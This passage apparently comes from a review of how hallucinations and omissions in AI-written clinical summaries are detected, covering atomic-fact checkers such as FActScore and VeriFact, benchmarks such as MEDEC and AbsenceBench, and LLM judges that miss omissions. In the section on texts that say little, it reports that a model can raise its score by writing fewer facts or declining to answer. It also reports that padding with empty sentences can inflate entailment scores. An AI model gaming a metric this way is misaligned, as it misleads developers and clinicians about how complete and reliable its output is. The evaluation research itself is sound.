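Trienes and colleagues then tested whether software could find the same losses. GPT-4, prompted to look for them, produced questions that at least partly matched 32% of the annotators' questions. A second method split the original into atomic facts and used entailment to check whether the simplified text conveyed each one. It matched 43%, but the simplified text already answered about a quarter of its questions, compared with 8.5% of GPT-4's.

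Annotators also disagreed about which losses mattered. When two of them read the same document, their agreement on which source sentences had lost information was 0.50 on a scale similar to kappa, and their agreement on the exact words was even lower. Some of the models' apparent misses may therefore be reasonable differences of opinion.

People who use simpler language may also receive less information from chatbots. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five models the same medical questions in technical and less technical wording. Answers to the less technical versions were slightly less complete, by about 0.1 on a five-point scale, although reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230. The study tested answers to questions rather than rewrites of a source.

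### When a missing detail is an omission

A patient told to "take ibuprofen 400 mg with food" needs to know the dose, but not that ibuprofen is a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug. Ondov and colleagues accept leaving out a difficult term if the reader can understand the main point without it, or using a more general term if the specific one isn't important. But their annotators often disagreed about how human writers had handled a term, partly because several ways of handling it can be valid at once.

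Whether a missing detail counts as an omission also depends on the purpose of the text. The task in PLABA is to rewrite a text sentence by sentence, keeping as much information as possible. In BioLaySumm, another competition, the task is to write a short summary of a whole article, which is expected to leave out much of the detail. Leaving out a secondary result could be an omission in PLABA but good editing in BioLaySumm.

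Two examples from FactPICO show the difference between minor and material omissions in summaries of trial results. One summary described a comparison of morphine and triamcinolone injections but didn't mention that the trial combined both with bupivacaine, a local anesthetic. The medical student reviewing it thought this unimportant, which is reasonable because the omission doesn't change which drugs the trial compared. Another summary reported that learning about a genetic risk hadn't made people eat more healthily, but left out that the comparison group had received general advice on healthy eating. This omission is material because the trial tested whether personalized advice worked better than general advice, not whether advice worked at all.

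Whether an omission matters can depend on the reader. For example, someone who has had a bad reaction to bupivacaine would want to know that the injections contained it.

Chan and colleagues recorded readers' questions about the abstracts to learn what they wanted. GPT-5.2's standard summaries covered 43% of these questions. When the model also received a profile of the reader, coverage rose to 56%, but the judge's score for factual support of its explanations fell from 0.64 to 0.51.

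## Checking each statement against the source

Most programs that look for hallucinations without a reference text check the generated text one statement at a time. They follow four steps:

1. Split the text into sentences or *atomic facts*, short statements that each carry one piece of information.
2. Find the passages in the source that bear on each statement.
3. Decide whether those passages support it.
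4. Combine the results into a score or a list of suspected errors.

For the note that names the wrong wrist, the first three steps might produce this table:

| Atomic fact from the note | Passage in the conversation | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has pain in the left wrist. | My right wrist hurts since Monday. | No |
| The pain began on Monday. | My right wrist hurts since Monday. | Yes |
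| The patient has no fever. | No fever. | Yes |
| Penicillin gave the patient a rash in childhood. | Penicillin gave me a rash as a child. | Yes |
| The patient may have a sprain. | It may be a sprain. | Yes |
| The doctor advised ibuprofen 400 mg. | Take ibuprofen 400 mg with food. | Yes |
| The patient should take it with food. | Take ibuprofen 400 mg with food. | Yes |

The third step usually tests for *entailment*. A passage entails a statement if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the statement. "My right wrist hurts" doesn't entail "The patient has pain in the left wrist", but it doesn't contradict it either, because both wrists could hurt. Checkers therefore treat a lack of support as a warning, even if nothing in the source contradicts the statement.

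### From sentences to atomic facts

Early entailment models learned from pairs of single sentences and did badly on whole documents. In an example from *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), a model compared an entire article with a three-sentence summary and put the probability that the article supported the summary at 0.91, although nothing in the article supported the summary's last sentence.

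SummaC instead compares every sentence of the summary with every sentence of the source. It keeps the best match for each summary sentence and averages these matches:

$$\text{SummaC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_{i} E_{ij}$$

Here $E_{ij}$ is the probability that source sentence $i$ entails summary sentence $j$, and $N$ is the number of sentences in the summary. In the example, the best matches are 0.98, 0.99 and, for the unsupported sentence, 0.04, so the summary scores their average, 0.67. A second version of SummaC learns to use all the probabilities for each summary sentence instead of only the highest. On six collections of news summaries, it averaged 74.4% accuracy across sound and faulty summaries, compared with 50% for guessing.

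This method suits articles better than conversations. If the doctor asks "Any fever?" and the patient answers "No", neither sentence by itself entails "No fever", so a correct note would get a low score.

Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, compare answers to questions instead, as PlainQAFact later did for lay summaries. If a summary says that the Knicks beat the Bucks and the article says that they beat the Rockets, the question is "Who did the Knicks beat?", and the similarity of the two answers is 0.20. The overall score is

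$$\text{QAFactEval} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\,o_k$$

where $K$ is the number of questions, $o_k$ is the similarity of the two answers to question $k$, and $a_k$ is 1 if the source can answer the question and 0 if it can't. On the SummaC collections, QAFactEval improved on earlier question-based scores by an average of 14%, and combining it with sentence entailment improved the results further. Its questions ask about noun phrases, however, so nothing guarantees a question that would reveal a missing "possible".

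Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, made the atomic fact the standard unit. They found that sentences by ChatGPT contained 4.4 facts on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Their score is the share of facts that the source supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by the source}]$$

$A_y$ is the list of atomic facts in text $y$, and the term in the sum is 1 for a supported fact and 0 otherwise. Six of the seven facts in the wrist note above are supported, so it scores 0.86. When Min and colleagues had people check short biographies against Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 58% and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71%. An automated version came within 2% of the human scores when averaged over many biographies, but mistakes about individual facts can cancel out in these averages.

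The formula assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they roughly meet these conditions. Medical notes often don't meet them, because clinicians disagree about which inferences are acceptable, a drug dose matters more than the day of the visit, and two notes in one record can give different diagnoses.

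### Checking a hospital summary against the record

Newer checkers keep the four steps but usually give the splitting and judging to a large language model. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, do this for hospital-course summaries, where the evidence for a statement could be anywhere in the patient's record. Llama 3.1 70B splits both the summary and the record into short statements. For each statement in the summary, a search program retrieves up to 50 statements from the record, along with the date and type of the notes they came from. Llama then chooses one of three labels and explains its choice:

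- *Supported* means that the record fully backs the statement.
- *Not Supported* means that the record contradicts it or backs only part of it.
- *Not Addressed* means that the record doesn't mention it.

VeriFact labeled 27 of the 30 statements in one summary, for a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct, Supported. It labeled a statement about his vomiting Not Addressed because the retrieved notes didn't mention vomiting. The summary also said that doctors had intubated him (put in a breathing tube) because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact labeled this Not Supported because, according to the nursing notes, he was intubated for a procedure. A checker that looked only for mentions of intubation and septic shock could easily miss this error.

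To evaluate VeriFact, the researchers took one summary by a clinician and one by Llama for each of 100 patients. They split each summary twice, once into sentences and once into atomic facts, which gave 13,290 statements. Three clinicians labeled each statement, and the majority label became the standard. The labeling took 1,618 hours.

On Llama's summaries, VeriFact matched the majority label for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of atomic facts. The later journal version raised the best result to 93.2%, according to HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026). The article bases its claim that VeriFact outperformed the clinicians on their highest agreement with one another, which was 88.5%.

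This comparison is misleading. In the 2025 paper, the 92.7% is for sentences and the 88.5% is for atomic facts. More importantly, VeriFact's labels are compared with a majority vote, which filters out individual mistakes, while each clinician's labels are compared with those of another clinician, who can also be wrong. If there were only two labels and clinicians made mistakes independently, two clinicians who agreed 88.5% of the time would each be right about 94% of the time, compared with 88.8% for VeriFact on the same atomic facts. For sentences, where clinicians agreed 84.7% of the time, the same calculation gives about 92%, close to VeriFact's result. VeriFact therefore seems roughly as good as one clinician at judging sentences and somewhat worse at judging atomic facts.

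High overall agreement is also weak evidence that clinicians agree on errors, because most statements in Llama's summaries were correct. For atomic facts that at least one clinician labeled Not Supported, the clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. That is about the rate expected when one clinician disagrees with the other two, so all three must rarely have agreed that a fact was unsupported.

VeriFact did worse on summaries written by clinicians, who had seen notes that were missing from the research database. Even when the researchers merged the two negative labels, agreement was only about 79%. They warn that VeriFact may do worse once a clinician edits an AI draft and adds information from the bedside. VeriFact also treats the record as true, so a misdiagnosis copied into the record can "support" the same mistake in a summary. Changing how the retrieved statements showed time and order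 made little difference to the results, so dates may help VeriFact less than hoped.

Llama 3.1 is now an old model, and it was checking summaries it had written itself. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) provides an updated set of 13,070 statements with labels from nine models, including versions of Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. This makes it easier to compare other judges on the same material.

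### How an average hides a lethal error

Scoring a summary by the share of its statements that are correct ignores how serious each error is. Suppose a discharge summary contains 20 statements, and its only error is an instruction to take methotrexate every day instead of once a week, which can kill the patient. It scores 0.95. A second summary, also with 20 statements, gives the wrong ward and the wrong day for a physiotherapy visit, so it scores 0.90. A hospital that rejected summaries scoring below 0.92 would accept the first and reject the second.

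The obvious solution is to show every unsupported statement to a clinician and not to average at all. VeriFact's output includes such a list. But false alarms then accumulate. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of correct statements, the chance that it flags something in a faultless 20-statement summary is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

or 33%. To stay within the 10% limit that Fox and colleagues set for a usable detector, it could wrongly flag only about one correct statement in 190.

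Another option is to correct the text automatically. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a program that checks each fact in an answer against retrieved passages and rewrites the ones it judges false. It repeats this up to three times and then rewrites the whole answer. Readers don't have to review a list of flagged statements, but if the program wrongly judges a correct statement false, it could replace it with an incorrect one.

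### What splitting can lose

Splitting a sentence can remove the words on which its meaning depends. These examples are invented.

| Original sentence | Atomic fact after careless splitting | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The X-ray shows a possible fracture. | The X-ray shows a fracture. | The hedge |
| She took warfarin until 2019. | She takes warfarin. | The date |
| Her mother says that penicillin gave her a rash. | Penicillin gave her a rash. | The speaker |

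When a splitter breaks a text into statements, it can drop a qualifier such as "possible", and the resulting error depends on which text loses it. If a correct summary says "possible fracture" and the splitter drops "possible", the checker compares "fracture" with the record and raises a false alarm. If the splitter drops "possible" from the record instead, a summary that wrongly states a definite fracture will pass. VeriFact splits both texts, so either mistake can occur.

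Splitting can also create nonsense. Llama wrote in one summary that several tests, including a chest X-ray, CT scans and an echocardiogram, showed no evidence of various conditions. The splitter produced the statement that the echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis, an infection around the eye.

*FactEHR* (Munnangi, 2024) examined 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems and found that models also differ substantially in how they split notes into facts. Two checkers could therefore give the same note different scores even if they agreed about every fact.

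*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) argues that people can't reliably tell by reading whether an extracted claim has kept enough context. In one example, a claim about what a man named John said omits that he was speaking on a particular podcast episode about electric vehicles, so fact-checkers could find evidence about the wrong occasion. The paper proposes adding the missing context and checking whether the verdict changes. The checker in *The Warrant Gap* (2026) uses the parts of a claim to find evidence but scores that evidence against the whole claim, so a hedge or date can still affect the result.

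Despite these problems, atomic facts can be easier to judge than whole sentences. Chung and colleagues found that 19.8% of the sentences in clinicians' summaries were impossible to judge as true or false, mostly because they were incomplete or vague. After a model rewrote the summaries as atomic facts, the figure was 0.4%. Clinicians also agreed more about atomic facts than about sentences. VeriFact's higher score on sentences doesn't prove that sentences work better, because 50 retrieved sentences contain about twice as much information as 50 atomic facts.

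### Removed facts and natural errors

Testing a detector requires texts with known errors. In *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, BN, Shing and colleagues (2025) created such errors by changing the source rather than the note. They started with consultation transcripts and clinician-written notes from ACI-Bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the atomic facts in a note, selected some of them, and rewrote the transcript to remove them. For example, if a note records knee pain and the new transcript doesn't mention it, the note now has a hallucination.

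The researchers call this data set Leave-N-out, where N is the number of facts removed. For example, "Patient is a 35-year-old male with hypertension" contains three facts (age, sex and condition), so removing them all makes N equal to 3. Medical scribes checked the 570 rewritten transcripts and had to correct only 428 lines.

For comparison, the researchers also collected natural errors. Four language models summarized consultations, and scribes counted the hallucinations, inferences and misunderstandings in each summary. The table shows how strongly each detector's score correlated with the number of errors, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The last column covers the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues had labeled.

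| Detector | Removed facts | Natural errors | BBC summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC (maximum, then average) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| AlignScore (sentence entailment) | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| FENICE (claims checked by entailment) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Claude, asked to count the errors | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Claude, checking the note's facts against the full transcript | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
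| Claude, comparing facts extracted from both texts | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| BioBERT embeddings, comparing facts extracted from both texts | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

FENICE was the best detector of removed facts but almost useless on natural errors. BN and colleagues suggest that it responded to the large changes in the rewritten transcripts, while natural errors are subtler. A removed fact leaves no trace in the transcript, and a missing topic is easier to detect than a wrong detail, which is what results when a model misunderstands a topic that is still there.

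Clinicians wrote the notes in Leave-N-out, while language models wrote the summaries with natural errors. Most of the ACI-Bench notes that Gupta and colleagues checked already contained hallucinations, so a note in Leave-N-out can contain errors even when N is zero, which adds noise to the results for removed facts.

Comparing facts extracted from both texts worked best on natural errors. BN and colleagues conclude that this approach generalizes well, but that seems too generous, because a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the number of errors. The estimate of 0.36 for Claude has a margin of ±0.11, so the approach's lead over simpler prompts is also uncertain. Claude had written some of the summaries it was checking, and the researchers found that it often failed to split text into atomic facts, which made it undercount errors. Correlations also don't measure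 how many faulty notes a detector would flag or how many false alarms it would raise.

The researchers were surprised that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with the full transcript than with a list of extracted facts. They suspect that the shorter list made the relevant fact easier to find. Current models handle long texts much better, so this result may no longer hold.

### MEDEC: finding errors without the source

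*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) tests the related skill of detecting whether a clinical text contains a medical error, identifying the sentence and correcting it. The model has no transcript or patient record, so it has to rely on medical knowledge and contradictions within the text.

Each of the 3,848 texts either is correct or contains one error in a diagnosis, the next step in care, a treatment, a drug or the organism causing a disease. Most come from medical board exams, and annotators with medical backgrounds wrote a wrong answer into the description of the case. In one, a young man who collapsed while pitching in a baseball game is diagnosed with aortic stenosis, although the findings point to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. The other 488 are real notes from hospitals in Washington state. Medical students put errors into half of them, and each error had to contradict at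 least two other parts of the note.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the models at deciding whether a text contained an error, with an accuracy of 70%. Two doctors who took part of the test scored 80% and 72%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored only 67%, but it flagged at least 93% of the errors of every type. The published figures imply these rates:

| Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
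| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 22% |
| o1-preview | 95% | 62% |

Among 1,000 notes of which 100 contained errors, o1-preview would raise about 95 correct alarms and 560 false ones.

Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest that models may do better on the exam cases because they have seen similar material in training. This could explain why o1-preview's accuracy fell from 73% on the exam cases to 58% on the private hospital notes, but not why Claude's rose from 68% to 75%.

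These scores are for 2024 models and are a poor guide to current ones, which have probably improved. Researchers still use the test. *Medmarks* (2026) includes it in a large suite of medical tests, and *MedGuards* (2026) uses it to evaluate a group of models that work together. High scores from newer models will need careful interpretation because the exam cases are public and may be in the training data.

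MEDEC is also easier than checking a real note in some ways. *MEDIC* (2024) points out that each text has at most one error, and *MedErrBench* (2026) points out that the texts are all in one language and cover few kinds of error. For detecting hallucinations, the most important limitation is that MEDEC has no source to check the text against. "Left wrist pain" is medically plausible, so a model could score perfectly on MEDEC and still miss the error in the wrist note.

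### Scores for increasingly wrong answers

In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores fall steadily as a text becomes less accurate. They took 100 general-knowledge questions with reference answers and had a language model write five versions of each answer. The first was a faithful paraphrase, and each later version contained more errors. For example, in an answer about American independence, the Declaration's date first changes from July 4 to August 5, 1776, and by the last version the year is 1781 and the colonies are escaping Spanish rule.

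Six language models rated the answers directly, given the reference answer. Separately, programs scored the answers by splitting both texts into claims and checking the claims one by one. A perfect score would correlate at −1 with the level of error. The direct ratings reached −0.62 to −0.74, and the claim-by-claim scores reached −0.82 to −0.87. The fairest comparison is for Llama 3.3 70B, which reached −0.74 when it rated answers directly and −0.83 when it only split the text and a small entailment model judged the claims.

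Part of this advantage comes from the design of the test. Each version changes roughly another fifth of the facts, so a score based on the share of correct facts will fall in an almost straight line, and this correlation is higher when scores do that. But the claim-by-claim methods also ranked the five versions more accurately, which doesn't require a straight line. The advantage is probably real for these models, although the experiments date from 2025 and didn't test a leading model as a direct judge.

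The results don't transfer easily to clinical notes. The programs compared each answer with a reference answer, which a hospital wouldn't have. The test also measures sensitivity to the number of errors, not their seriousness, and the only harmless edit it includes is the initial paraphrase. Gharsallah and colleagues cite earlier work showing that adding empty sentences, such as ones beginning "the document discusses", raises the score some entailment checkers give a text.

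### A text that says little

Deleting sentences can also raise a score. Removing the unsupported sentence from the three-sentence summary in *SummaC* raises its score from 0.67 to 0.985. That is reasonable when the deleted sentence is wrong, but deleting a correct sentence that only weakly matches the source raises the score as well.

In the wrist example, a note that reads only "Wrist pain." contains one atomic fact, which the conversation supports, so its FActScore is 1. The faithful note and the note that leaves out the penicillin reaction also score 1. A developer choosing between two systems by this score would have no reason to prefer the more complete one, and would favor the shorter one if the longer one made a single mistake.

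Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score by writing fewer facts or declining to answer. ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies, and its 58% score covers only the ones it wrote. Chung and colleagues also say that VeriFact can't detect omissions. Llama's summaries had a median length of 164 words, about half that of the clinicians' summaries, and VeriFact's scores don't show whether they left out anything important.

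An omission can make a supported statement misleading. Suppose a patient says, "I take ibuprofen every day, but I stopped yesterday because I was vomiting blood." The first half of the sentence supports a note that says "Takes ibuprofen every day", and a checker that retrieves only that half will pass it. *The Warrant Gap* has a separate label for statements that are defeated by missing context, but its method doesn't solve the problem.

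If the note leaves out that the patient vomited blood, neither a better entailment model nor a stricter cut-off will catch the omission. The first step takes statements only from the note, so the checker has no statement about vomiting blood to compare with the source.

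## Why language-model judges miss omissions

The most direct way to look for omissions is to give a language model the source and the generated text and ask whether anything important is missing. Researchers call a model used this way an *LLM judge*. In tests on clinical notes, these judges usually noticed invented or altered statements, but most did little better than guessing at detecting missing facts.

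### Deleted lines in poems and code

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a much simpler version of the task. Each of 14 models received a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and had to identify the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. A short conventional program could do this perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71% on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

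For comparison, the researchers left the poems and code intact and added lines from *Harry Potter* at the same rate. The table shows the scores of the three models that did both tasks.

| Document | Finding added lines | Finding deleted lines |
|---|---|---|
| Poems | about 99.5% | 30–74% |
| Code | at least 86% | 29–36% |

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a line from *Harry Potter* stands out in code even to someone who has never seen the original, while an invented "wrist tender" doesn't stand out in a clinical note. But this doesn't explain why the models did so badly at finding deletions, which takes only a line-by-line comparison. They also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging because a clinical note may omit only one important fact.

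The researchers suspect that the cause is *attention*, the mechanism that determines which parts of its input a language model uses at each step. Roughly, every word in the input has a key, and the model draws most on the words whose keys best match what it is currently processing. The model can match the keys of an added line, but a deleted line leaves no keys in the edited copy for it to attend to.

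To test this idea, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 67% to 83%, GPT-4.1 mini's from 36% to 52% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40% to 62%. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also makes the task easier by showing where the gap is. A model can then find the neighboring lines in the original and copy whatever is between them.

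Someone checking a clinical note can't put a marker where the penicillin reaction should be without already knowing that it is missing. A note also isn't an edited copy of the transcript, and most of what it leaves out doesn't need to be included.

All the models tested in AbsenceBench date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. Fu and colleagues warn that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can find omissions in general, because their test covers only deleted text, not missing meaning.

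### Clinical notes with one error each

Fox and colleagues tested judges on clinical notes from which a known fact was missing. They work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in showing that ordinary judges fail and that their method works better. However, they published the test notes, the prompts and the judges' answers, and one of the judges that did badly was Composo's own.

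Their benchmark contains 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. The clean notes are mostly the repaired reference notes described earlier, which models had checked against audited lists of facts from the transcripts. To create most of the omissions, a model found every statement of a particular fact in the note, and software then deleted some or all of those statements. Models from two companies checked that the intended text was gone, that no other fact had disappeared and that the note still read naturally.

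Removing a fact completely was difficult because clinical notes repeat themselves. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed the checks, compared with 114 of 151 attempts that deliberately left a trace of the fact. The benchmark therefore records how much of each fact survives. Suppose a clean wrist note says "Allergies: rash after penicillin in childhood" and repeats in the plan "Avoid penicillin because of childhood rash". The researchers distinguish three kinds of omission:

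| What survives | Example | Number of notes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both statements are gone. | 150 |
| A fragment | Only "Allergies: rash in childhood" remains. | 86 |
| A restatement | Only the sentence in the plan remains. | 57 |

Of these 293 omissions, 151 are critical, 103 supporting and 39 peripheral by the severity criteria described earlier. Another 202 pairs have an added or altered statement instead of an omission. The researchers set aside the remaining five pairs because they had used the consultations in them to develop prompts.

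### Eight versions of the same judge

Fox and colleagues built eight judges from one model, GPT-5.4, by varying three things. Each judge checked either only that the transcript supported the note or also that the note was complete. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. They either asked it once or combined eight of its answers. The first two results columns show paired discrimination, and the other three concern omissions in single notes.

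| Judge | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omissions | AUC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only, yes/no, eight times | 0.904 | 0.509 | 0.512 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only, score, once | 0.911 | 0.549 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only, score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 0.549 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
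| Support and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 0.542 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 0.562 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 0.573 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 0.575 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

All eight judges could usually tell which note of a pair had an added or altered statement, with paired discrimination of 0.79–0.94, but they scored only 0.50–0.63 on omissions. Four of them had no instruction to look for omissions, so scores near 0.5 are unsurprising for them. The four that also checked completeness are a fairer test, and they scored only 0.54–0.63.

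The best judge did better when the note no longer stated the deleted fact anywhere (0.69) than when a restatement remained (0.53). In 55 of the 61 pairs with a restatement, it was under a different heading from the deleted statement. A doctor who looked only at the list of allergies, for example, could miss it, even though the note arguably has no omission. The best judge also did somewhat better on critical omissions (0.68) than on peripheral ones (0.57).

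The researchers had made all the added and altered statements for an earlier version of the benchmark, so differences in construction could have affected the comparison. But the best judge's gap between the two kinds of error grew slightly, from 0.305 to 0.329, when they counted only the newly built omissions. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. On MEDEC, where people with medical training wrote the errors, the same judge's paired discrimination was 0.83 instead of 0.94, still far above its result for omissions.

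### Why paired scores are too flattering

Paired discrimination requires a corrected copy of the note, which a clinic doesn't have. The best judge gave the note with the omission a lower score than the corrected copy in 43% of pairs, the same score in 41% and a higher score in 16%. The measure counts ties as half, so the published 0.63 is the 43% plus half of the 41%.

When the judge sees only one note, it detects an omission only if its score falls below a fixed cut-off. In an early trial of four prompts, clean notes scored on average only 0.36–0.55 points out of 10 higher than notes with omissions. Ordinary differences between notes can easily hide a gap that small.

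In the table, the best judge flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean notes, a difference that chance could explain. If 100 of 1,000 notes had an omission, it would raise about 8 correct alarms and 59 false ones. The yes/no judge with the highest detection rate would raise 42 correct alarms and 289 false ones. A different cut-off wouldn't help much, since no judge had an AUC above 0.575.

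### Attempts to improve the judges

Fox and colleagues tried five kinds of remedy. For the first three, the table gives the ranges across the judges they compared.

| Change | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Check completeness as well as support | from 1.0–9.6% to 4.7–42.3% | from 1.5–8.9% to 5.7–32.1% |
| Give a score instead of a yes/no answer | from 9.6–42.3% to 1.0–8.3% | from 7.4–32.1% to 1.5–6.5% |
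| Ask eight times instead of once | from 1.0–40.3% to 2.4–42.3% | from 1.5–31.8% to 2.1–32.1% |
| Add an instruction to report omissions | from 13.1% to 25.6% | 12.1% both times |
| Optimize the prompt automatically | from 13.0% to 8.4% | 6.4% both times |

Asking about completeness made the judge flag more notes, both sound and faulty. The same happened on MEDEC, although its texts contain no omissions. There, adding a request to check completeness raised the detection rate from 88% to 97% and the false-alarm rate from 53% to 73%. The AUC, which measures how well the judge separates sound texts from faulty ones, barely moved, from 0.80 to 0.81.

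Scores had the opposite effect and made the judges flag fewer notes of both kinds. Repeated votes changed little. Combining eight scores mainly broke ties, some correctly and others incorrectly. For the judge that scored completeness, the share of pairs in the right order rose from 27% to 43%, while the share in the wrong order rose from about 10% to 16%.

Rewording the prompt was a partial exception to the researchers' general conclusion that the remedies only moved judges along the same poor trade-off between detections and false alarms. Composo's own judge was originally instructed that omissions were not errors. Deleting that instruction didn't help, and the detection rate fell from 16.4% to 13.1%. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the rate to 25.6%, and the false-alarm rate was the same for all three versions. Still, the judge missed about three-quarters of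 the omissions, and its false-alarm rate was above the researchers' 10% limit.

A longer, hand-written prompt with eight worked examples also beat chance, detecting 8.4% of omissions with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. Few clinics would want a checker that misses so many omissions, even if it rarely raises false alarms.

For the last remedy, the researchers used GEPA, a program that tests a prompt on examples, has a second model study the failures and write a new version, and keeps versions that score better. They ran it three times:

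- The first run produced a prompt that flagged 9% of the clean notes used in development. On new notes it flagged 22% of clean notes and 23% of notes with omissions.
- The second run accepted only one new prompt, which did worse than the original.
- The third run kept the consultations for writing prompts, choosing among them and final testing separate. On the 20 consultations used for choosing, the best new prompt for a whole-note judge raised paired discrimination from 0.615 to 0.688. On the 47 reserved for the final test, the gain was 0.004.

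The original prompt had scored between 0.53 and 0.65 in repeated runs on those 47 consultations, so a gain of 0.004 is meaningless. The gain of 0.073 on the 20 consultations could also have been chance, and testing on only those 20 would have meant adopting a prompt that didn't work.

### Another model and more room to reason

The researchers also ran two of the eight judges on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the same prompts. Paired discrimination was still higher on added or altered content (0.95 and 0.96) than on omissions (0.55 and 0.68). But in all three runs, the judge that scored both support and completeness detected 19–21% of omissions in single notes, with a false-alarm rate of 1–4%. This meets the researchers' definition of usable detection. If 100 of 1,000 notes had an omission, this judge would raise about 20 correct alarms and 8–32 false ones.

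The claim that ordinary judges can't usefully detect omissions in single notes therefore applies to GPT-5.4 as the researchers used it, not to language models in general. They switched off its step-by-step reasoning and limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, to match what they say companies typically spend on such checks. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off completely, so its better result could be due to the model, the reasoning or both.

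More reasoning seems to help. On the 151 pairs reserved for final testing, high reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67 with a simple prompt that asked for a score. With the long hand-written prompt, it rose only from 0.635 to 0.649. Results on added or altered content also improved, so the gap between those errors and omissions didn't close, although this part of the comparison used only 20 pairs.

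The limit on reasoning may also have hampered the search for better prompts. The winning prompt from GEPA's first run included an instruction to start by listing the important facts in the transcript, but the judge had little room to do this. With more room, the same prompt's score rose from 0.55 to 0.67, and it became one of two methods that detected omissions at a usable false-alarm rate. Fox and colleagues never repeated the search with reasoning switched on, so the search may have rejected other prompts that would have worked.

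### Incomplete, but for different reasons

Judges may also miss omissions because their criteria for what a text should include differ from clinicians'. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines chatbots' answers to patients' health questions. These answers have no transcript to check against, so an omission is information that the answer leaves out and a clinician thinks the patient needed.

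The researchers used two collections of answers. In MedExpert, clinicians had marked omissions in 540 answers about young adults' mental health and pregnancy. In HealthBench, clinicians had listed what a good answer should contain, but GPT-4.1 decided whether each of the 1,281 answers contained those items. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM 70B and GPT-5 Mini) then judged the answers on a three-point scale, a five-point scale of potential harm or a checklist written for each question.

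The judges' AUC was 0.49–0.56 on MedExpert and 0.50–0.66 on HealthBench. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have to read at least 90% of all answers, so the judges would save them almost no work.

These ranges exclude the checklist results on HealthBench, where the AUC was 0.85–0.93. The judges used the same clinician-written checklists that GPT-4.1 had used to label the answers, so the result mainly shows that models agree on whether an answer contains a listed item. On MedExpert, where a model had to write the checklist, the AUC was 0.50–0.51.

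Adding worked examples and an instruction to search for gaps mostly made the judges stricter. On HealthBench, these additions raised Llama's detection rate on the three-point scale from 4% to 47%, but the published figures imply that its false-alarm rate also rose, from about 1% to 28%. Llama's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63 while GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58, so DeLucia and colleagues' statement that the AUC stayed flat is true of the best results but not of every judge.

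Even when a judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they often identified different omissions. They named the same core omission in 24.6% of cases, partly overlapping omissions in 45.2% and entirely different ones in 30.2%. In one case, about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician said the answer should have warned about weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge instead flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as preeclampsia, which involves dangerously high blood pressure.

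GPT-5 Mini did this matching using a few examples the researchers had labeled, so the percentages are approximate. The judge isn't necessarily wrong when it flags a different omission than the clinician did, and many doctors would probably want the advice about preeclampsia too. But a program that revised the answer to add what the judge flagged would still leave out the warning the clinician wanted. The finding also affects how to read detection rates such as those of Fox and colleagues, which count a flag as correct even if it was for something other than the missing fact.

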